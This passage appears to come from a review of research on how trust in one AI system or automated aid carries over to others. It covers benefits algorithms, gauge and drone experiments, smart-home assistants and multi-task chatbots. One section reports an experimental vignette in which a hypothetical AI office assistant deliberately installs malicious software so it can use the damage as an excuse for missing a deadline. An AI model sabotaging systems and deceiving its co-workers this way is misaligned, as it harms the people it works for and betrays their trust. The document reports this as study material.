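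In some later studies, Longoni and colleagues told participants that between 35 and 40 per cent of benefits calculations were inaccurate, to give everyone the same starting expectation. This helps only a little, because the figure covered all calculations and participants could still assume that algorithms made more than their share of the mistakes.

### Are algorithms all alike?

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived homogeneity. Social psychologists have long found that people see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group, and algorithms are outsiders to everyone. In one study, 502 participants read about Michigan's unemployment benefits and judged Arkansas's, then rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work around the country were to one another. The average similarity rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, a much larger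 difference than in expected errors.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of a difference between two groups works through a third variable. Here, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors, and the remaining 0.19 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This result fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker because participants rated similarity after they had judged Arkansas's algorithm. Someone who had just predicted that it would fail like Michigan's had a motive to call the two alike.

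Longoni and colleagues also tested a rival explanation in the same study. People may blame an official's mistake on a bad day, which has no bearing on other officials, but they can't explain a program's mistake that way. The researchers measured whether participants saw internal or external causes, and this explained none of the gap. But they asked why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, for instance from intrinsic or extrinsic motivation, not why the calculations had come out wrong. This was therefore a poor test of the bad-day explanation, which is still plausible.

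The gap was about as large among participants who scored high on a test of AI knowledge as among those who scored low, which agrees with the result from the technology workers. The test had 16 multiple-choice questions about AI and algorithms, and participants averaged 9.9 correct answers, where guessing would have given about 5. Other kinds of knowledge could still matter. It would help here to know whether Michigan and Arkansas bought their software from the same contractor, and someone can understand what a neural network is without knowing that. Longoni and colleagues also point out that their test did not cover everyday knowledge of products such as Alexa and Siri.

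They supplied that missing fact in their next study, which provides the best evidence for their theory. Half of the 403 participants read an extra note. In that half, those judging algorithms read that states rely on different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common.

| | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| With the note | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Among people who read the note, the difference between algorithm and person was no longer significant. Because they were chosen at random, the note must have caused the 0.64-point drop for algorithms.

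This result also partly makes up for the missing comparison group. If people simply expected algorithms to be bad at calculating benefits, learning that the algorithms came from different contractors should not have reassured them. Longoni and colleagues use this good argument to separate transference from algorithm aversion. If the note worked only by blocking carry-over, then carry-over between algorithms was at least 0.64 points, which is the closest the paper comes to measuring the failure's effect. But the note was heavy-handed. It told participants that it would be "hard to group these algorithms in one homogeneous group", and some of them may have given the answer that the researchers seemed to want.

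Longoni and colleagues call the negative inference about other agencies' systems "perhaps" unwarranted, because agencies build their own software or hire various outside firms. Participants had no way of knowing that, and without other information it is sensible to suspect that two states use similar software for the same job. They may have suspected this too strongly at first, but they readily dropped the suspicion when they learned otherwise, which is roughly consistent with the benchmark for reasonable carry-over.

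Another study, of 400 people, is harder to interpret. The gap between algorithm and person was larger among people who felt less comfortable with new technology, and was statistically significant only above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort (the average was 3.41). Uncomfortable people may be more likely to generalize from one algorithm's failure to others. Or they may expect algorithms to fail regardless of the story they read about welfare claimants in Britain. The study had no group that read no story, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

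### Oversight, applications and the police

Longoni and colleagues report that human oversight "eliminates" algorithmic transference. In that study, 304 participants read that either an algorithm or a person had gotten most of Michigan's disability calculations wrong. Those who read about the algorithm then judged one of two systems in Ohio. Expected errors averaged 5.39 for an algorithm that made the final decision and 4.30 for one that helped a person decide. A third group read about the human failure and judged a human official, and their average of 4.60 was about the same as the 4.30 for the algorithm that helped a person.

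However, only the Ohio system had a person in charge. People who think a human check catches mistakes would expect fewer errors from that system even if they had never heard about the Michigan failure. So the study is decent evidence that people find oversight reassuring, but it doesn't show that oversight stops one tool's failure from lowering trust in another.

In three further studies, participants rated from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely) whether they would apply for a service if they needed it. They were told to suppose that their state used an algorithm (or a person) to run the service.

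| Service | Algorithm | Person | Gap | Part of the gap that ran through expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Aid to poor families | 3.97 | 2.93 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Consumer complaints | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The participants in the second row were parents of children under 18 or were expecting a child. If their answers reflect what they would do, some families would go without money they need because a program calculates it. But the last column weakens the claim that transference is to blame, because the belief that the second algorithm would make mistakes explained only 24–30% of the reluctance. The rest must have another source, and the obvious explanation is that people dislike having an algorithm decide their claim, whether or not another one has failed.

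The same pattern appears in the one study that asked explicitly about trust. Two hundred people read that an algorithm or a person had failed at helping the police in Allegheny County prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if they used an algorithm or a person for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 with an algorithm and 4.02 with a person, the widest gap in any of the studies. Expected errors accounted for 0.36 of the 1.5-point gap. However, the ratings measured trust in a police department, and many people might distrust one that uses software to look for child abuse even if they hadn't heard of the failure in Allegheny County.

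Longoni and colleagues also compared algorithms with brands. They had 299 participants read about miscalculated unemployment benefits and rate how much they expected another algorithm, person or brand to make errors. The ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. Participants mostly thought that people had made the brand's decisions. A headline about a company's error may therefore harm its competitors less than a headline about "an AI" making the same one.

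### An AI that misbehaves on purpose

Unlike the work of Longoni and colleagues, *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison group who read about an assistant that did nothing wrong, so the effect of the bad behaviour can be measured directly.

In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, on the day of an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its co-workers' work suffered, and many were told off. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary specialised software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law against an authority's orders, and rated chatbot assistants or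 human personal assistants in general on the same items.

The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal, a name that people in a pilot study had found neither very human nor very machine-like. This time participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows how many points higher, on a seven-point scale, the ratings for immoral behaviour were among people who had read the bad version. The last column divides the second figure by the first and corresponds to r in the benchmark.

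| Who misbehaved | Rise for the assistant | Group rated | Rise for the group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Human | 2.63 | Human personal assistants | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| AI called Ezal | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Human called Ezal | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 | 0.03 |

One bad chatbot therefore did make people think worse of chatbots, and one bad AI made them think worse of AIs in general. In the first experiment, one bad human assistant also made people think worse of human assistants, and the difference between the two groups' rises was not significant (p = 0.07). Manoli and colleagues conclude that there was no double standard there. The ratios hint at one, because the chatbot's own rating rose less than the human's while its group's rose slightly more. (The paper's text has the chatbot's own rating rising more, but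 its averages show the opposite.)

The second experiment showed a clear double standard. Carry-over to AIs in general was still substantial, but carry-over to humans in general had disappeared. The researchers had used a name, which makes a person seem more of an individual, widened the groups from assistants to all AIs and all humans, and asked everyone about both groups. Any of these changes could explain the difference, but widening the groups seems the most likely. Participants had spent their lives among humans and could hardly learn much about them from one saboteur, but most had far less experience of AI, so a single case could reasonably change their views more.

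Asking everyone about both groups let Manoli and colleagues check whether a nasty story had simply put readers in a mood to think badly of everything. The results held when they took into account what people said about the other group. The AI's misconduct also lowered the moral concern that people thought AIs in general deserved, from 4.28 to 3.65 out of 7.

These are moral judgements, and the researchers did not ask about trust. They most closely match integrity trust, but participants judged the software's character rather than a company's honesty. Someone could decide that chatbots are more likely to cheat and still trust their arithmetic. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites this work as showing that people generalised "distrust" to all AI systems, which goes beyond what the researchers measured. The misconduct was also unusual. Sabotaging the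 office to get out of work is very different from inventing a citation, so the size of the effect may not apply to ordinary errors.

### Machines that cannot learn

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, ran four experiments in different settings and found each time that people generalised an AI's error more broadly than a comparable human error. This supports Longoni and colleagues' main result with evidence from another research group. Dai and colleagues explain it differently, though, attributing it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

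Reich and colleagues had already found that people rate an algorithm's capacity to learn below a psychologist's. That belief explains why someone would expect the same tool to fail again, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would trust a different tool less, since that tool may never have had the fault. People must also assume that the two tools started with the same weakness, which is perceived homogeneity again. The loss of trust in the second tool probably depends on both beliefs, that AIs share faults and that they won't learn to correct them.

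If similarity is the main cause, a company whose rival has failed should explain how its own product is built differently; if rigidity is, the company should instead show that its product improves, as Reich and colleagues did with their algorithm's rising accuracy. Nobody has compared the two messages in one experiment.

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied whether one algorithm's failure affects trust in algorithms that do unrelated work. They designed a survey experiment in which people did several tasks with help from algorithms. They proposed that trust carries over through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. On this theory, a bad forecast from one program makes people less confident about working with AI in general, and so less willing to use a program that sorts things into categories,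 even if they don't see the two programs as similar.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports that Richardson and colleagues found people were less willing to use other, unrelated AI systems after one system performed poorly. It also calls carry-over between systems "a robust phenomenon". That seems about right for tools that do the same job, but it's premature for unrelated tools because the evidence comes largely from this one finding. The paper's summary of the finding also gives no effect size, so readers can't tell whether people's willingness to use the other systems fell a little, which could be reasonable, or a lot.

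### When people let people down

Trust often carries over between humans too. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, with nearly 12,000 participants. In ten of them, people exchanged cash with one partner in online games and later decided whether to trust a different one. In the other 11, they read about everyday situations, such as asking a co-worker to keep a secret or lending something to a neighbour, and learned whether the other person had proved trustworthy. A single betrayal made people less willing to trust the next person in a similar situation.

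Roberts gives two reasons. Betrayal feels bad, so people avoid risking it again, and they also treat each person as a sample of a larger group, such as rideshare drivers. The second reason is the kind of learning the benchmark describes. Longoni and colleagues' participants therefore presumably carried some of the official's failure over to the next official, so the gap between algorithms and people leaves out any carry-over common to both.

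*Once bitten, twice shy* reports six studies, some with economic games and some with real donations to charity, in which people saw a betrayal and then decided whether to trust someone new. Trust fell only when the newcomer belonged to the same group as the betrayer, even if the group was little more than a label. None of the studies involved AI, but "AI" is the same kind of label.

The games also produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory of algorithmic transference. When Roberts and colleagues paired people with algorithms, participants' trust did not fall, even after an algorithm had kept all their money. "People don't lump AI agents together," Roberts says, because they don't see dealings with them as social. Longoni and colleagues, by contrast, say that people lump algorithms together more than they do humans.

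Both may be right about their own experiments. A benefits algorithm that miscalculates reveals a weakness that other benefits algorithms could share. An algorithm that keeps the money in a laboratory game has made no mistake, and players may assume that the experimenters programmed it to do so. They learn nothing from it about whether AI is competent, and they may have nobody to feel betrayed by. The saboteur AI in Manoli and colleagues' experiment did make people think worse of other AIs, but the story gave it a dishonest motive, which a program in a cash game lacks.

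The other difference is that players in the games made decisions, while readers of the stories gave ratings. Of the experiments here, only the games are known to have tested carry-over between algorithms with money changing hands, and they found none. That should lower confidence that the drop in people's ratings of a second AI would also appear in how they use it.

### Does success carry over too?

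In the benchmark, good news about one tool should raise expectations of another by the same fraction that bad news lowers them. In studies of trust between people by Roberts and colleagues, participants whose first partner proved trustworthy were more willing to trust the next one, but the fall in trust after a betrayal was about twice as large as the rise after a good experience. The difference isn't necessarily a bias, because most people expect a co-worker to keep a secret and so learn more from a betrayal than from a kept secret. Likewise, people who already expect an AI tool to work well would learn more from a failure than from a success. If a tool has a poor reputation, a success might raise trust in it more than another failure would lower it.

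This research has not shown whether one AI's successes change how people judge another. Longoni and colleagues tested only failures, and Manoli and colleagues compared bad behaviour with neutral behaviour and suggested that later work test good behaviour. Nikolova and Angrisani's *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question, at least by its title. In March and April 2024, they surveyed 1,491 members of a panel that represents US adults. Half of the participants read three short texts about advances in AI: the language abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and chatbot companions such as Replika. The other half read about scientific advances without AI in the same three fields, such as how babies learn language through rhythm. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted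 the advance it described.

People trusted the AI advances less in every field, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. Nikolova and Angrisani write that information about AI advances "decreases trust", but they mean compared with the other texts. Nobody rated an AI advance without reading about it, so reading may have raised trust in each one, lowered it or left it unchanged.

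The paired texts also differed in more than whether they involved AI. In the dating pair, one group read about romance with a chatbot and the other about the role of oxytocin and dopamine in love. Trusting a product to be a good companion is different from believing a finding about brain chemistry. The medical texts both described ways of fighting cancer, so the small gap between their ratings is probably a better guide to how much the AI label lowers trust. Participants rated only the advance they had just read about, so the experiment can't show whether reading that an algorithm detects cervical cancer would make anyone more willing to trust a different AI with an X-ray.

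## Experiments with several automated aids working side by side

Since the early 1990s, engineering psychologists have studied people who work with two automated aids at once, mostly gauges, alarms and drones. In many of these experiments, one aid's errors reduce people's trust in the other, even though they can watch the other perform. Watching it ought to reduce this carry-over, because it gives them more information than the readers who judged Kentucky's benefits algorithm, who knew almost nothing about it except that it was an algorithm.

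### Two gauges, then four, then eight

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) gave 36 people a simulated drone mission in which they tracked a moving target while watching two gauges for system failures. Each gauge had its own automated aid to diagnose failures, and participants could accept or ignore its advice. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016).

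Component-specific trust and system-wide trust lead to different behaviour when a perfect aid is paired with an unreliable one. An operator with component-specific trust judges each aid by its own record, so they accept the perfect aid's reports and double-check only the unreliable aid's. An operator with system-wide trust treats the aids as one unit, so one bad aid lowers their trust in all of them. Keller and Rice's participants behaved more like the second operator. They seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability.

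A follow-up that Rice and colleagues describe used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, because one bad aid makes up half of a two-gauge system and might naturally lead people to distrust all of it. The follow-up also dropped the tracking task, and its faulty aid missed real failures, whereas the earlier one had raised false alarms. Trust was still system-wide. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

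In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. They measured compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) separately from reliance in a narrow sense (leaving a gauge alone while its aid is silent). False alarms and misses both made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, and false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts people, whereas they may never notice a miss.

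### How much trust the good aid loses

If operators judged every aid by the average reliability of the set, one faulty aid would reduce trust in the others less as the set grew. They would treat a perfect aid next to a 75% reliable one as 87.5% reliable, a loss of 12.5 points. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, the average is 96.25%, so each perfect aid would lose less than 4 points. But operators would also treat the faulty aid as about 96% reliable, which is probably the more dangerous mistake.

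Most later studies found something between full averaging and separate judgement. Trust falls most for the faulty aid and by a smaller amount for the good ones, which researchers call the pull-down effect. A weight w can represent how far people judge each aid by its own record:

perceived reliability of an aid = w × its own record + (1 − w) × the average of all the aids

When w is 1, trust is component-specific, and when w is 0, every aid gets the same rating. If w is 0.6 and the two aids are 100% and 75% reliable, the operator treats them as 95% and 80% reliable. Compared with a pair of perfect aids, the good aid's rating is 5 points lower and the faulty one's is 20 points lower, a ratio of 0.25.

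Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point out that researchers count any contamination between aids as system-wide trust. The label therefore covers every value of w below 1, from a trivial drop in trust to a complete merging of trust across the aids. A long list of studies supporting system-wide trust is good evidence that trust carries over, but it gives little idea of how much.

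Much of the carry-over in the gauge experiments is hard to justify as ordinary learning. In the four-gauge follow-up, the researchers gave participants accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability, which should have left them almost nothing to learn about one aid from another's performance. However, this evidence is about how much people depended on the aids, which is behaviour rather than trust. Someone already looking at the panel to check a gauge with an unreliable aid can check a gauge with a reliable one with little extra effort, and may do so without trusting the reliable aid any less.

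### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart house, either with sliders or by delegating a room to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice. For 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. For the next 48, it was only 60% reliable in the living room but still perfect in the other rooms. After each stage, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

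The table gives the average ratings, and the share of trials in which students delegated the room.

| Assistants | Room | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice | Other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices | Living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices | Other three rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

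Students who heard four voices lost trust in the living room, but their trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. Lopez and colleagues call this component-specific trust. Among students who heard one voice, trust in every room changed, which the researchers interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three good rooms rose by 19 points, which is odd if these students treated the house as one unit, because the bad room should then have pulled trust in the others down. They ended with a gap of 44 points between the good rooms and the bad one, compared with 18 points among students who heard four voices. Trust was arguably better calibrated with one voice, since the good rooms had worked perfectly throughout and deserved a trust rating far above 45.

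The good rooms may have looked better by contrast with the bad one. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) found that when people work with a good aid and a worse one, the worse one can bias their view of the good one in either direction. The direction and size of this bias depended on whether participants believed the pair were two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. Students may instead have learned from 48 more trials that the good rooms worked, but that doesn't explain why students with four voices didn't learn the same. A group whose lights never failed would have helped to separate contrast from learning, but the experiment didn't include one.

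The assistant's wording may also have limited the damage to trust. When it failed, it said it had been unable to adjust the lights in the living room, so students knew exactly where the fault was. They also heard this message rarely, since the average student would have encountered about four or five failures at the rates in the table.

Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of voices did not affect use, but it is safer to say that the experiment left this unsettled. On average, use of the good rooms rose by about 17 percentage points with one voice and hardly changed with four, which suggests an effect. Their test of whether the pattern across rooms depended on the number of voices was not significant (p = 0.295), but with 41 students in each group and very large differences between individuals, it could easily have missed a real effect.

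### Passengers who imagine a failure

Passengers have much less information than operators, since they never see most of an aircraft's automation at work. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 people in Europe to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot announced that the masks' automation had failed and there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat-back video screens.

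Trust was lower across the five devices after the failure, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations if the two groups were the same size. In most cases it fell nearly as much for the unrelated devices as for the masks. Winter and colleagues call this illogical "to some extent". The qualification is fair because one airline maintains all of this equipment, so a fault in the masks is some evidence about how well it maintains the landing gear. But that evidence is much too weak to justify nearly equal falls in trust.

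Rice and colleagues repeated the scenario with 94 Americans. They gave another 120 a new scenario in which a rental car's low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. They report that distrust spread to the other devices in both scenarios, including the car's cruise control and antilock brakes. But their main test averages the failed device with the four others, so it could show a drop even if people had lost trust only in the failed device. The loss of trust also varied greatly between devices, unlike in the European study. The American data therefore fit a partial pull-down better than a complete merger.

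Rice and colleagues also tested whether about a dozen characteristics, including age, income and education, predicted how much trust people lost in devices that had worked. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The researchers infer that system-wide trust appears regardless of people's other characteristics. However, their aircraft analysis included only 49 people who had read about the failure, so it could have missed several modest influences.

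In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) asked 400 people in the United States and India to imagine that their plane descended unexpectedly and the pilot admitted a mistake. These participants trusted the aircraft's automated devices less than did people who imagined an uneventful flight. Here too, feelings about the situation partly explained the difference. Mehta and colleagues analysed the other devices and crew separately from the pilot, which avoids the averaging problem.

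Perceived homogeneity can't easily explain this result, because people don't see a pilot and a video screen as much alike. But both belong to the same flight, and passengers may have been judging the airline, or just reacting to a frightening story. In all these scenarios, it is unclear what passengers were judging. A passenger who gives the landing gear a lower rating may mean that this airline can't be trusted to maintain it, which would be a judgement about an organisation rather than about automation.

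### Operators with more practice

Operators' trust in one machine can be independent of their trust in another. Lopez and colleagues describe two studies from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which could run automatically or by hand. One subsystem sometimes failed while the others worked perfectly, and trust in the reliable subsystems did not follow trust in the faulty one. Those participants worked over several days, whereas most later experiments took less than an hour.

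The best-known recent exception is an experiment with fighter pilots by Lyons, Mator and colleagues, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 experienced pilots each flew six missions in an immersive cockpit simulator, monitoring four drones per mission. One drone made an error in four of the missions. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly.

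Mator and Piper described the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while data collection was still under way. In the error, a drone lagged in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report it within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target. Pilots also rated their trust in the drones and the mental effort of working with them.

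With only 13 pilots, the absence of a significant fall in trust is weak evidence that trust didn't fall. If each pilot contributes one average difference, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A pilot's choice of drone can show which one the pilot trusts most, but not whether trust in the whole group of four has dropped. A pilot who had lost the same amount of trust in all four would still have to pick one, and would presumably pick the same one as before.

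The error, a drone briefly lagging and then recovering, was also much milder than an aid being wrong 30% of the time. Because no novices flew the same missions, the experiment can't separate the effect of the pilots' expertise from the effects of the realistic setting, the headset prompts or the small error. Lyons cautioned that this was one study with a small sample and called for replication.

### When the expert errs and the AI does not

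Many people encounter AI through a professional who uses it. A patient may see a technician make a mistake and the AI correct it in the same appointment, and then has to decide how much to trust the technician, the AI and the two as a team.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested this with 157 people who planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. In half the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. The error was always corrected, so every participant received a valid schedule.

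Participants who saw the error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, even though they lost nothing from the error. Their trust in the AI barely changed. Trust in the adviser fell most without AI and least with automatic monitoring, but those differences were not statistically significant.

In a medical experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine that they were patients and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. When the results were combined with those from the advising experiment, for a total of 323 people, the expert's error lowered all eight ratings of the expert that the experiments shared, while trust in the AI again changed comparatively little. Trust in the team of expert and AI did not change significantly. In the medical task, people rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored the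 scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help.

Mehta and colleagues' passengers more or less blamed the flaps for the pilot's mistake, but Kim and colleagues' participants did not blame the AI for the expert's. The benchmark may explain the difference. The passengers had no evidence about the flaps, so they had to guess from what they knew about the flight. Kim and colleagues' participants saw the AI do its job correctly, so they had little reason to judge it by the expert's error.

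It is more surprising that trust in the AI did not rise, since catching a mistake is a harder test than approving a schedule that was already right. People may have assumed from the start that software would catch an invalid course, so seeing it do so gave them no reason to trust it more. A clinic that hopes to build trust in its AI by letting patients watch it correct staff could reduce trust in the staff without increasing trust in the AI.

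The AI was always right in both experiments, so they did not test the reverse case, in which the AI makes the mistake, the expert catches it, and the patient must decide whether to trust an expert who uses such a tool.

### What helps people judge each aid separately

Lopez and colleagues describe work by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw in which participants received performance feedback on every component of a system. The participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the others. In the formula, feedback raised w, but not to 1.

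Making the aids look different has done less to reduce carry-over. Kluck and colleagues, as Lopez and colleagues report, gave some participants four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and others four that looked alike. Trust was system-wide in both groups. The fighter pilots flew with drones called "Snake" and "Lion", and mixing the two types made no detectable difference either. But Longoni and colleagues did reduce carry-over with a short note about separate contractors. Operators can tell very little from appearance about whether two drones could share a fault, and separate contractors are a much better reason to think that they don't.

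A shared interface seems to affect trust, but the smart-home study is the only one here that varied the interface, and its shared voice raised trust in the good components. A company that gives all its tools one assistant can't infer from this that a failure in one tool will lower trust in the others, or that separate voices would prevent that.

Expertise is the most promising explanation, but it has been the least well separated from other factors. Experienced pilots and people who practised for days judged each aid separately, while students with under an hour of practice often did not. But Lopez and colleagues point out that the experiments also differ in what they call decisional freedom. In many of the studies that found system-wide trust, people worked under time pressure or did a second task, and may have had no attention to spare for judging each aid separately. Workload can't be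 the whole explanation, because the effect remained when the four-gauge experiment removed the second task. Having novices practise on the gauges for a week would be a straightforward way to test how much of the rest experience explains.

Nearly all of these aids were simple devices with one narrow job, such as raising an alarm or holding formation, and participants usually learned quickly whether the device had done it. Someone using two chatbots may not discover an invented citation for weeks, if ever. Without quick feedback, that user can't easily judge each chatbot on its own record, so trust could well carry over more between language models than between gauges. The experiments with gauges, lights and drones can't settle this, and the same difficulty arises within a single chatbot that writes code, translates letters and answers medical questions.

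## Experiments with one assistant used for many tasks

People ask the same chatbot to correct their grammar, plan their holidays and identify things in photographs. If a holiday plan goes wrong, the user may also start to doubt the grammar advice. The two tasks require different abilities, but one company built one model to do both, so a bad plan is probably some evidence about the rest of the product.

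### What people carry from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks between participants. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

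Participants carried some of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. If one person's belief at the end of a task was 10 points higher than another's, the first person's starting belief in the next task was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues call this carry-over irrational because the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in the next. But participants couldn't know that, so some carry-over was reasonable.

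The 3-to-4-point figure is a correlation between two beliefs and doesn't measure the effect of an error. Someone who likes technology might rate the AI at 85% after the travel task and 80% before the grammar task, while a sceptic might say 55% and 65%. Answers like these would produce a strong correlation even if neither person had inferred anything about grammar from the travel plans. General attitudes did matter in this experiment, where each extra point on a five-point measure of propensity to trust automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. The carry-over remained after the researchers adjusted for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking, but they didn't include propensity to trust in that check.

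Two analyses in the paper's appendix come closer to measuring the effect of errors, and both give much smaller figures. One used the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task instead of the participant's belief about it. Accuracy 10 points higher, or one fewer error in ten rounds, predicted a starting belief only 0.9 points higher. Because the order of the tasks varied, general optimism can't easily explain this result. But it may understate the full effect, because by the third task everyone had done the other two and differed only in which one they had done last.

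The other analysis compared each person with themselves, which removes stable differences between optimists and sceptics. The carry-over fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant. This figure is probably too low, because a participant's starting belief in the second task is an outcome in one comparison and part of the predictor in the other. It is therefore likely that experience in one task affects beliefs about the next, but by well under 3 points for every 10.

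The effect on reliance would be smaller still. A belief 10 points higher was associated with roughly 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. At that rate, even a 3-point carry-over would raise the chance of letting it answer from 50% to only about 51%.

### Updating by counting right and wrong answers

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. When the evidence is a series of right and wrong answers, the rule amounts to counting. Suppose a user expects a tool to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had already seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones. Each new answer is added to the count:

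belief = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) ÷ (all imagined and observed answers)

If the tool's first answer is wrong, the user's belief should fall to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. If the next answer is right, it should rise to 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. After ten rounds with six right answers, it should be 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, whatever order the answers came in. If a user's 80% belief rests on 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, it should fall only to 79% after the first error.

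Biswas and colleagues measured how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking them before each task what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to move to 82% or 73% is reasoning as if they had already seen ten answers. The researchers then compared how much people's beliefs actually changed with the change the rule prescribed. Beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the prescribed change). In the example, the first wrong answer would lower the user's belief from 80% to about 76% instead of 73%.

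The benchmark comes from people's own predictions, so the finding is partly that people react less than they expect to. Some participants may have exaggerated how much one answer would sway them. Their predictions were also noisy, and noise in the benchmark would push the estimate below 1 even if everyone updated correctly. Fewer than half of the rounds passed the strictest quality check, although looser checks gave similar results, from 0.47 to 0.49. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, which fits with slow updating.

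### Failing at something easy

People don't treat every wrong answer alike, as the counting rule does. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, people take it as a sign that the AI is poor in general. This is a sensible way to judge people, since a student who can't add fractions will probably struggle with algebra, while one who fails a hard algebra problem may still be quite good at maths.

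The inference misleads when an AI's ability is uneven and it fails tasks that people don't find hard. The made-up figures in the table show why. In each row, the observer initially thinks the person or AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one failure.

| Failure | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief that it is strong, after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |
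| Person, hard problem | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Uneven AI, easy problem | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Uneven AI, hard problem | 10% | 30% | 25% |

An observer who judges the AI as if it were a person would lower their belief to 9% after it fails an easy task, when 25% is justified. After it fails a hard task, their belief would be too high.

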